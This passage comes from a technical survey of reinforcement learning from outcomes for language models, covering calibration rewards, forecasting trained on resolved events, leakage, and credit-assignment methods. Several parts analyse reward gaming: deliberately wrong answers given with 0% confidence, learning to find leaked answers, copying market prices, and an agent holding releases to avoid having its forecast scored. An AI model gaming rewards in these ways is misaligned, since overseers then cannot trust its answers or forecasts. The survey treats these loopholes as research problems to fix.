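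In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. They show that, for large groups, the division pushes the model's stated probabilities towards values proportional to pₖ/σₖ, where pₖ is the true probability of outcome k and σₖ is the spread of the group's rewards when k happens. In the two-outcome case with a Brier reward, this pulls a model that correctly states 70% towards 84%, and once it states 84%, towards 92%. With more outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion weights, with and without the division. The division worsened both the Brier and the log score, whichever of the two was the reward, while accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the damage was to calibration, and in these runs the model became overconfident.

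The division is less harmful in mathematics, where a program always gives the same answer the same mark, right or wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses this case and finds that the size of GRPO's update depends on how much the rollouts in a group disagree. The division therefore changes how much each question counts in training, but the right answer still earns the highest reward.

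### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Often a developer wants a model to give an answer and say how likely it is to be right. A Brier reward for the confidence alone has a loophole, because a model can give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which adds the two rewards together:

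R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q = p. A model that states q = p gets an expected reward of p², as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also calculates, so it always does better by choosing the answer that is more likely to be right. For such a model, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

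This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. If the log score replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 60% chance earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer pays better. Let λ be the reward for a right answer and S(q, c) the score for confidence q. Damani and colleagues prove that better answers always pay at least as well if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

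For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2p, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed λ is enough. In practice, a large λ would nearly solve the problem. At λ = 10, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher expected reward only when the alternative has less than about a 0.01% chance of being right.

The proof also shows that a score need not be bounded in both directions, although the penalty for a right answer given with low confidence must be. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proposes a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, but the expected reward is still highest at q = p, and an honest model's expected reward is higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

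Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in that answer. They trained it with GRPO but left out the division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

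| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that always stated 100% confidence would get the same figures as the right-or-wrong reward, since 63% accuracy would leave a gap of 37 points. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question it trained on, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it halved the error, but stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. In mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy was almost unchanged. A separate model trained to predict whether answers were right did as well on ECE in mathematics and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but this approach requires running a second large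 model.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Prompting the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The gains can be much smaller on other tasks. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to predict how much faster one version of a GPU program would run than another, choosing among eight ranges. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.441 to 0.335 with a reward for correctness plus a Brier term, to 0.410 with correctness alone, and to 0.416 with correctness plus a score that penalizes distant misses more than near ones. Right-or-wrong rewards therefore don't always worsen calibration.

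### Confidence during a long task

An agent can also state at every step how likely it is to eventually succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this in text-based household tasks, using Brier rewards based on the final result. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no loss of task success, although each version of the reward had only one training run.

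The agent improved less at telling success from failure. Hathidara measured this with AUROC, the probability that a step from a successful attempt has a higher stated confidence than a step from a failed one. AUROC rose by only 0.05 to 0.10 in the first three steps, where a score of 0.5 is chance. The trained agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A release agent with the same weakness would learn that large migrations are risky before it learned to notice that it had skipped an important test.

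In a separate experiment on recorded shopping tasks, Hathidara tried six forms of the confidence reward, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.88. One of them, an improper score based on the distance between the confidence and the result, reached 0.84. This doesn't show that improper scores produce calibrated probabilities, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A model can rank its attempts well while stating 99% for attempts that succeed 70% of the time.

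A confidence reward can also change the release agent's decisions. Suppose the company subtracts the Brier score of the stated outage risk from the reward for each release, and still gives 0 for holding. Releasing at a risk of p is now worth 1 − 5p − p(1 − p) on average, even if the agent states p honestly. This is positive only when p is below about 17%, but the company wants the agent to release at risks up to 20%. The agent would hold some changes to avoid having its forecast scored. To prevent this, the company can train the forecasts on past releases, because their outcomes are on record whatever the agent decides.

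### When reinforcement learning is needed

If the outcome is known, a trainer may not need reinforcement learning to teach a model to assign probabilities. Antunes and colleagues build small models that choose among fixed options, such as the units of a public legal office that could handle a letter from a court. The models give every option a probability in one pass, without writing text.

To compare two ways of training such a model, let qₐ be the probability it gives option a, and let cₐ be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The trainer could sample one option according to these probabilities and give it the reward cₐ − qₐ. The average REINFORCE gradient is then

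Σₐ qₐ(cₐ − qₐ)∇log qₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − qₐ)∇qₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (qₐ − cₐ)²

The first step uses the same logarithm rule as the derivation of REINFORCE. The last sum is the Brier score over all the options, so on average this reward moves the weights in the direction that lowers the Brier score, but half as far as training on the score directly would. With a reward of cₐ alone, the model would get the most reward by putting all its probability on one option. *SanSi* (2026), which describes another model of this kind, explains that subtracting qₐ prevents this because a wrong answer is then penalised more, and a right answer rewarded less, the more probability the model gave it.

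Antunes and colleagues conclude that when the right option is known, a trainer should minimize the score directly. This has the same optimum as reinforcement learning and avoids the noise of sampling. Reinforcement learning is appropriate when the trainer sees only the result of the option chosen. For example, if the office sends a letter to the wrong unit, it learns that this unit was wrong but not which one was right.

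In practice the noise may matter little. *SanSi* compares reinforcement learning with a direct loss in three pairs of runs. Accuracy was similar, at 71.6 to 71.7% for reinforcement learning and 71.3 to 72.6% for the direct loss. Reinforcement learning had the lower ECE in all three pairs, averaging 0.076 against 0.093.

The argument for a direct loss is also weaker for a model that investigates before it answers. Once the company knows whether a release caused an outage, it can score any probability the agent might have stated, so a direct loss can improve the probability at the end of a given report. But the agent reaches that probability through searches, tests and several hundred tokens of reasoning, which it chooses by sampling. The company can't calculate how the score would have changed if the agent had run a different test. Reinforcement learning can still make useful tests more likely,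 because it compares the scores of whole trajectories.

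## Training on real events after they resolve

Forecasting is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a model can learn judgement from later outcomes. In January, well-informed people disagree about whether a government will fall by March, and nobody can look up the answer, but by April it is known. Since 2025, several research groups and companies have trained language models on thousands of such questions, mostly with proper scoring rules as the reward.

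### How a past event becomes a training question

Waiting for events to happen would make training slow, so most of these studies use past events that occurred after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its pretraining text ends. The model has not seen how these events turned out, so a developer can ask it to forecast the result of last spring's election, for example, and score the forecast immediately.

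In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues freeze a collection of news articles at a chosen date, and their software writes a yes-or-no question about an event that should be settled after that date. The model in training reads the question and articles from before the date, then samples four rollouts, each ending in a probability. A second language model, the resolver, reads later news to determine whether the event happened, and the researchers discard any question it can't settle with high confidence. Each rollout receives the log score for its probability, and training compares that score with the average of the four.

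The resolver never sees the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise to the rewards, but the forecaster can't raise its reward by tailoring its answers to the resolver.

The release agent's company could train the agent the same way on its own past releases, asking it to predict whether each change would cause an outage within seven days. The agent would see the code, tests and incident record as they stood on the day of release, and the company would take the answer from the outage log. But Turtel and colleagues trained on 5,120 questions, and at twenty releases a week the company would need almost five years to collect that many.

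### Keeping later information out

If the model can get the answer without predicting it, training rewards the model for finding the answer rather than for judging well. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, distinguishes two kinds of this leakage. In parametric leakage, the model's weights already hold the outcome because the pretraining text described it. In feature leakage, the material the developer supplies with the question contains later information.

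The remedy for parametric leakage is to use events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, but developers don't always publish that date. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models, which gave inconsistent answers when asked for their cutoff. The researchers therefore tested them only on events after April 2025, when the finished Qwen3 weights were released and could no longer change.

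Feature leakage is harder to prevent. A newspaper may update an article without changing its date, and a search engine may rank an old article highly because of what happened next. Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly snapshots of news sites instead of live search, and gave the model nothing from the month before an event resolved. Their questions could also leak answers, because a language model wrote them from news articles. Over 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer. A second model rewrote or rejected most of these, and a text search removed the rest.

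Leakage damages training as well as testing. When Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved its forecasting, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more.

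Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. Suppose that in June a researcher collects already resolved questions about whether an event would happen before the end of the year. In most of them the event will have happened, so a model could do well by always answering yes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* handles this by testing only on questions that were originally due to close before the collection date. All its test forecasts are also dated after the last training question resolved. The model trains on the questions once, in date order, because repeated passes let it memorise outcomes.

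The release agent would need similar precautions. Its search of past incidents must not return the report on the outage it is trying to predict, and its copy of the code must not include the emergency repair that followed.

### What the trained forecasters gained

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 software-generated questions. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. With each question, the model saw news headlines from before the forecast date.

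On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market price at the time of the forecast did better, at 0.151. A version trained on only the 10,000 market questions scored 0.199. The rest of the gain came from the extra training questions and from combining seven answers to each question, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

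The researchers also simulated a one-share bet on every question, in whichever direction the model disagreed with the market. The trained model made $52 and o1 made $39, assuming they could always trade within a cent of the last price. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still profit if its disagreements contain some information. The runs also confirmed that GRPO's division by the standard deviation does damage. With it, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

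Turtel and colleagues left out the division when they trained Qwen3-32B for *Future-as-Label*. They tested the model on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and 500 questions from their own software, all with forecast dates after the training period.

| Model | Brier, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier, generated | ECE, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
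| Same, median of seven answers | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the untrained model's forecasts were almost worthless. Poor calibration was much of the problem. An average gap of 0.218 between stated probabilities and real frequencies adds at least 0.218², or 0.047, to the Brier score. Shifting the untrained model's probabilities to match the frequencies on these questions would have brought its score down to 0.20 or lower. More than half of the improvement could therefore have come from correcting the probabilities, without any better understanding of events. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing a trained forecaster with a separate program that only recalibrates the original model's answers, and they cite one such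 program that beat fine-tuning for forecasting.

All four people who wrote *Future-as-Label*, and three of the five who wrote the earlier study, work at Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for generating this kind of training data. They have released the *Future-as-Label* model and training data, so others can check the results.

Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained the larger gpt-oss-120b using Thinking Machines' training service. It described the work in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post on Thinking Machines' site. Before training, Mantic's research agents gathered information on each of about 10,000 questions and stored a summary. The model read the summary and used special tools to describe when the event might happen. Software then used this description to calculate the probability that the event would happen by the deadline.

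Mantic tested the model on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025, using a log score rescaled so that always predicting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. Always predicting 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, scores 22.3. Without the research and tools, the model gained only 3 points from training and never reached the full system's starting score of 38.6. Outcome training seems to have taught the model mainly to make better use of good evidence.

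One weakness is that the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, well past the test tournament. The test questions were new to the model, but it could have learned facts about later events during training. Splitting the questions by date, as in the Lightning Rod studies, would rule this out.

### Open questions and transfer to other tasks

A model can get a yes-or-no question right by luck about half the time, and the reward then reinforces whatever reasoning came before. Chandak and colleagues therefore used questions whose answer is a name or a place, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. They produced 52,183 such questions from about 248,000 news articles and trained OpenForecaster-8B on these and 2,000 yes-or-no questions.

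The researchers first used the reward from Damani and colleagues described in the previous section, which caused a problem on open questions. Under that reward, an honest answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average. A best guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.0025, hardly more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. The model answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions. Adding another point for a right answer raised the average reward for the 5% guess to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The change improved both accuracy and the Brier score.

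On 302 test questions from news outlets not used in its training data, OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, and on the exam-style GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. None of these three tests involves forecasting, so training on news events can improve a model's calibration on other kinds of questions.

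Forecasting skill carried over less easily. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on open questions, it got no better at yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they mixed both kinds in the final training set. If a change of question format can block transfer, practice on elections may not improve an agent's decisions about database migrations.

### Filling in the reward the next day

An agent trained on past events can't practise live web search, because the search would find the answer. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. At 8 p.m. each day, the system gives an agent 500 questions that should resolve by the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The agent must search the web at least once before it states a probability. The system stores the whole trajectory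 without a reward. At 8.30 p.m. the next day, it looks up the results, assigns each stored trajectory its negative Brier score as the reward and updates the model.

Han and colleagues ran this for eight days with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each day's version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. The trained models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had been trained only on yes-or-no questions.

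This method prevents leakage, but it has drawbacks. On average, 35.65% of questions had no available result at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. If postponed or slowly reported events differ from the rest, the model learns from a biased sample. The agents could also look up market odds while searching, so they may have partly learned to find and copy good forecasts.

Stored rollouts also go out of date. On Han and colleagues' schedule, the model makes its forecasts half an hour before each evening's update, so it has already changed once by the time the rewards for those forecasts arrive. A release agent with daily updates would learn from decisions that a week-old version made. The company could update the agent weekly instead, but the agent would then learn more slowly.

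An agent that searches during training can also learn how much to search. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model learned to gather its own evidence for prediction-market questions. Its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout, while its accuracy rose and its calibration error fell by 31%. The release agent's task is closer to this than to forecasting from a prepared summary, because the release agent also has to decide when it has investigated enough.

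### Single outcomes or market prices

In a thesis, by contrast, Levy found that market prices worked far better than single outcomes as targets for a forecaster.

Part of the evidence comes from the arithmetic test described earlier, in which a small model learned either from true answers or from random draws that treated each answer as a probability. Levy repeated the random version with more seeds. After 512 examples, the model gave the true answer about 65% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. It reached 67.5% when rewarded for format alone and 75% when rewarded for the true number. Random outcomes therefore did slightly worse than format rewards, which carry no information about the answer, though the difference is only one standard deviation.

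With real questions, Levy first used outcomes as the reward and let models of up to 14 billion weights look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up forecasting 50% for every question. Levy then used the prices of the 512 busiest Polymarket questions as targets and gave the models short news summaries. The cross-entropy between the smallest model's forecasts and the prices fell from 1.66 to 0.42, where lower means closer agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without this training, scored 0.62. These scores measure agreement with the market, which Levy had trained the small model to achieve, so they don't show that it was better at predicting events.

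Noise and scale explain much of the conflict with the other studies. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60% and the market price implies 65%. A model that learns from the price will be off by five points however many questions it trains on. A model that learns from outcomes gets a 1 or a 0 each time, and the average of n such results has a standard error of √(0.24/n), which falls to five points only after 96 comparable events. Prices are therefore the better training signal until there are enough examples to average out the noise in outcomes. Levy's arithmetic test had 512 examples, whereas the successful outcome-trained models had from about 2,600 questions (in *FutureWorld*) to 110,000. Levy also thought that models could probably learn from outcomes, but orders of magnitude more slowly.

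Levy added a second explanation in a note of October 2026. The experiments all used GRPO with division by the standard deviation, which pushes forecasts towards 0 or 100%, and Levy now believes this weakens the outcome-based results. The division could explain why random outcomes did worse than format alone in the arithmetic test, where every right answer was between 25 and 75. It doesn't readily explain why some models gave 50% for everything, since it should have made them overconfident. Noise or poor evidence from Wikipedia seems a more likely cause of that result. Repeating both experiments without the division would help to show how much it affected the results.

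A model that learns only from market prices will find it hard to beat the market, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The paper recommends using prices and outcomes together, and describes an earlier method that did so. If the market price implied a 60% chance and the event happened, the method accepted forecasts between 60% and 75% as correct, so the outcome determined the direction of the correction and the price limited its size. Prices are also unreliable when few people trade, and there is no market for most decisions, such as those that depend on whether the payment system will go down next week.

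### How the best systems compare with people

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on its benchmark. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

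The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used statistical adjustments to compare them with answers to newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that continuously improving machines are being compared with a fixed human score. The institute acknowledged the problem and planned to collect new human predictions in the autumn.

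*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different difficulty, which is that some forecasters on ForecastBench may do little more than repeat the recent market price they are shown. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is a little harsh, because the scoring uses a price ten days newer than the one in the prompt. But the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 50. Copying the price unchanged would have earned about 71.

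Live tournaments provide more recent comparisons with human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last two leads were not statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the public Metaculus Cup in August 2026. These results are more convincing than claims of parity from tests on past events. Leakage makes those claims hard to trust, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

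The best specialised systems are therefore about level with the best people on this kind of question, but this doesn't show that outcome training is the reason. Cassi's system combines several models with careful searching and filtering. Mantic's system beat most of the professionals in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025, before the company had fine-tuned any model for forecasting. The evidence for outcome training comes from the comparisons of the same model before and after that training.

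Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks how far this success extends beyond traditional questions, for example to conditional forecasts such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Decisions depend on such forecasts. The company needs to know the risk of an outage if it releases the change today and the harm to customers if it waits, but only one of those conditions will come true.

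### Programs, shares and research ideas

Developers can check some judgements much sooner than they can check an election forecast. Khan and colleagues trained their model to predict the speed of GPU programs, called kernels, because compiling and timing each one takes longer than writing it. When engineers searching for faster kernels do time one, the measured speed provides the ground truth for another training example.

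The researchers wanted the model to pick out the kernels most worth timing. They ranked the candidates by predicted speed, timed only the top few per cent and compared the fastest of these with the fastest overall. Averaged over several cut-offs, the untrained model found 82.9% of the best available speed-up. Training with a correctness reward plus a Brier term raised this by 2.1 percentage points, and training on correctness alone lowered it by 1.3. Both changes are smaller than the untrained model's standard deviation of 3.9 points over three repeats. They also tested the trained model in a real search, which generated four times as many candidates as an ordinary search but timed only the quarter that the model ranked highest. With the same number of timings as the ordinary search, it found a faster kernel on three of six tasks, one of about the same speed on a fourth, and kernels 5% and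 7% slower on the other two.

Share prices also provide many outcomes, but they are far noisier. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, built a simulator in which a model can look up only the prices and news available on a given date. They first fine-tuned models on example investigations generated with hindsight, keeping only cases that seemed predictable from the evidence of the time. Then they used the shares' actual returns as rewards. On their benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 24.0 to 47.0, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 27.4 to 54.7. The gains looked smaller on the full set of 412 cases from the latest period, where the larger model scored 35.2 and the smaller one 25.9. A simple rule that follows recent price trends scored 28.3 on the same cases.

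Outcomes for research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, take years to arrive and are harder to define. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations as the outcome. It pairs papers from the same field and year, one with many more citations than the other, and trains a model called Scientific Judge to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. A second model, Scientific Thinker, is then trained to propose research ideas, with Scientific Judge providing the reward.

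The pairing removes the advantage of older papers and larger fields, but citations also depend on fame, fashion and how well researchers carried out the work. Scientific Thinker's reward is also less directly tied to outcomes than the forecasters' rewards are. Nobody has yet tried or cited its ideas, so its reward is a prediction of what the research community would think, learned from papers that researchers had already chosen to write.

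## Dividing credit among the steps of a trajectory

GRPO gives every step of a rollout the same advantage, whether the final reward is a Brier score or a mark for a safe release. Credit assignment methods instead try to work out how much each step changed the result.

### The value of a state and the advantage of a step

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value of a state, V(s), is the agent's chance of success from that state under its current policy.

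Suppose the company gives the agent an old change that caused an outage. The agent gets a reward of 1 for holding the change and 0 for releasing it, and currently holds it in half of its rollouts. One rollout goes as follows.

| Step | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the code and notices the migration | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Tries the migration on a tenth of the rows and concludes that the full run will take seven minutes | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.40 |
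| Reruns the tests and notices that one was skipped | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Releases the change | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

The fall to 0.15, the third estimate, shows where the rollout went wrong. Trying the migration was sensible, but once the agent had written down seven minutes as a fact, it was unlikely to look for past incidents. The credit for each step is the change in value, plus any reward r that arrives at that step:

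Aₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The four credits add up to −0.50, the final result (0) minus the starting estimate (0.50). The total always equals this difference, because the sum adds and subtracts each estimate in between once. A mistake in one of those estimates therefore moves credit between neighbouring steps without changing the total. If the third estimate had been 0.45, the faulty conclusion would have got −0.10 and the harmless test run −0.25.

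The release itself receives a credit of only −0.20 because, by that point, the agent released the change in 80% of rollouts, so releasing was only slightly worse than its average behaviour. Holding would have earned +0.80. The credit for the same action therefore changes as the policy changes.

For an agent, the change in value equals the advantage only on average, because the change also includes luck. If the incident database happens to be down when the agent searches it, the chance of success may fall even though the search was a good idea.

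### Reasoning in one response and acting over many turns

Zhang collects 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, of which 56 introduce a way of assigning credit. Twenty-one of those are for reasoning within a single response, 31 are for agents or for both, and four are for teams of agents.

The two settings tend to differ in ways that affect which methods work. In a single response, the text so far is nearly the whole state, so a trainer can return to any point by feeding that text back into the model. An agent's state also includes files, databases and web pages, some of which the agent can't see and some of which its actions have changed. Mathematical steps are broadly alike and can often be checked one at a time. An agent's turns range from choosing a strategy to formatting a report, and whether a search was worthwhile depends on what it returns. Zhang also argues that few of an agent's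 turns are decisive, and that the decisive ones are often hard to recognise until the task is over.

These differences matter more as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that a single reward or pass mark becomes less informative as the number of steps grows, and that researchers usually respond by scoring individual steps.

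### Learned critics

PPO uses a critic to estimate the value of each state. Training the critic reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed in the rollouts.

The step credit then usually comes from generalized advantage estimation, which blends the change in value at one step with the changes at later steps. With δₜ for the change at step t, the formula is

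Aₜ = δₜ + γλ × δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² × δₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the developer chooses. With γ at 1 (no discount), the release agent's steps get the following credit.

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the code | +0.05 | −0.16 | −0.50 |
| Draws the faulty conclusion | −0.40 | −0.43 | −0.55 |
| Reruns the tests | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
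| Releases the change | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

At λ = 0, each credit depends on two neighbouring estimates, so an error in either affects it. At λ = 1, the later estimates cancel, and the credit is the final result minus the estimate just before the step. This credit is right on average even when the critic is poor, but it also reflects luck and mistakes in later steps. In this rollout, reading the code gets −0.50 because of what the agent did next.

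Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) report in *VinePPO* that, for a policy with 7 billion weights, a critic of the same size and its optimiser take 112 GB of memory. To test how accurate critics are, they sampled 256 new endings from each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems and used the share that reached the right answer as the true value. The share of the critic's estimates within 0.05 of that value started low and rose only to about 65%. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than chance.

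These critics looked well trained by the usual measure, with predictions that explained 70 to 90% of the variance in rewards. This may be because a critic can score well by learning which problems are easy. For credit assignment, a critic must also tell apart two continuations of the same solution, which is harder. The critics' errors also grew towards the end of a solution, and Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critics had memorised typical openings and couldn't generalise to the more varied later steps.

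Long, unproductive stretches can also give negative credit to useful earlier steps. Suppose a useful search raises the estimated chance of success from 0.40 to 0.50. The agent then repeats itself for fifty turns while the estimate falls by 0.01 a turn, and fails. With λ at 1, the search's credit is its own gain of 0.10 minus the later loss of 0.50, or −0.40. Successful rollouts would normally make up for this. But *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the estimate keeps falling on average during such stretches, and they last long enough, even the average credit for a useful early step can turn negative.

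One remedy is to cut off a rollout once the agent stops making progress. In a test on a number-guessing game, each rollout ended at the first guess that contradicted earlier feedback. Success rose from 92% to 94% with PPO and from 61% to 91% with GRPO. GRPO has no critic, so better value estimates can't explain its larger gain. Training on fewer useless turns probably helped in itself.

Some critics work on whole turns. ArCHer, which Zhang describes as the pioneer of this approach for language-model agents, trains a critic to predict the reward after each complete turn and uses that prediction as the reward for the tokens within the turn. The release agent's critic would make five or six predictions per rollout instead of thousands. ArCHer's critic also learns from stored attempts by earlier versions of the agent, which would suit a company that gets only twenty outcomes a week. SWEET-RL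 gives the critic information that the agent never gets, such as the correct answer. The release agent's critic could be given the report on the outage, since the company needs the critic only during training.

### Fresh continuations from intermediate points

VinePPO, the method that Kazemnejad and colleagues propose, does away with the critic. It returns to the start of each reasoning step, has the current model finish the solution several times from there, and takes the average reward as the value:

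V̂(sₜ) = (1/K) × Σₖ R(τₖ)

Here K is the number of continuations, nine by default, and τₖ is the kth continuation. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the model doesn't train on them directly.

Nine continuations give a rough estimate. In the release agent's rollout, the true drop at the faulty conclusion is 0.40, and its estimate would have a standard error of about 0.20. The two gains of 0.05 would be too small to detect. But the errors are unbiased, so they average out over many rollouts, unlike a critic's systematic errors. In an experiment with a smaller model, accuracy rose as K went from 1 to 3 to 9, and even K = 1 and K = 3 worked reasonably well.

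Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion weights on school and competition mathematics. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for every combination of model and dataset, ahead of PPO, GRPO and three other methods. All the methods trained on 64 attempts per problem, but VinePPO also needed the extra continuations, which made each round of training up to five times slower than PPO for the smaller model and up to twice as slow for the larger one. The fairest comparison is therefore by training time on the same hardware. VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds of the time with the larger one, even though the researchers had tuned the settings for PPO.

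The method requires restarting from the middle of a trajectory. For a mathematics solution, the trainer only has to feed the text so far back in. For the release agent, the company would have to restore the test database, the files and the tool sessions to their state at that point. Nine continuations from each of the four points before the agent's steps would take 36 such restorations, and Zhang notes that resetting a single environment can take from seconds to minutes. The company already knows that the old change fails, so it can score each continuation as soon as the agent decides, without causing another outage.

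### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Rollouts for the same task often pass through the same state, so a trainer can compare what happened next in each. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which finds identical states across a group of rollouts and, for each state, compares the rewards that followed the agent's actions.

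The GiGPO example comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one rollout, the agent opens the second item on a results page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another, it goes to the next page and never finds the product. The results page occurs three times across the two rollouts, with a different action each time. GiGPO discounts the final reward by a factor γ for each remaining step. With γ at 0.95, opening the first item is worth 0.95, opening the second is worth 0.95³ = 0.86, and going to the next page is worth 0. Subtracting the average of 0.60 gives the three actions scores of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60.

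The ranking is right, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from the mistake. It scores lower than opening the right item only because of the discount for wasted steps. With so few rollouts, an action's credit depends heavily on what the agent happened to do next. GiGPO therefore keeps GRPO's usual advantage for the whole rollout and adds this step credit to it.

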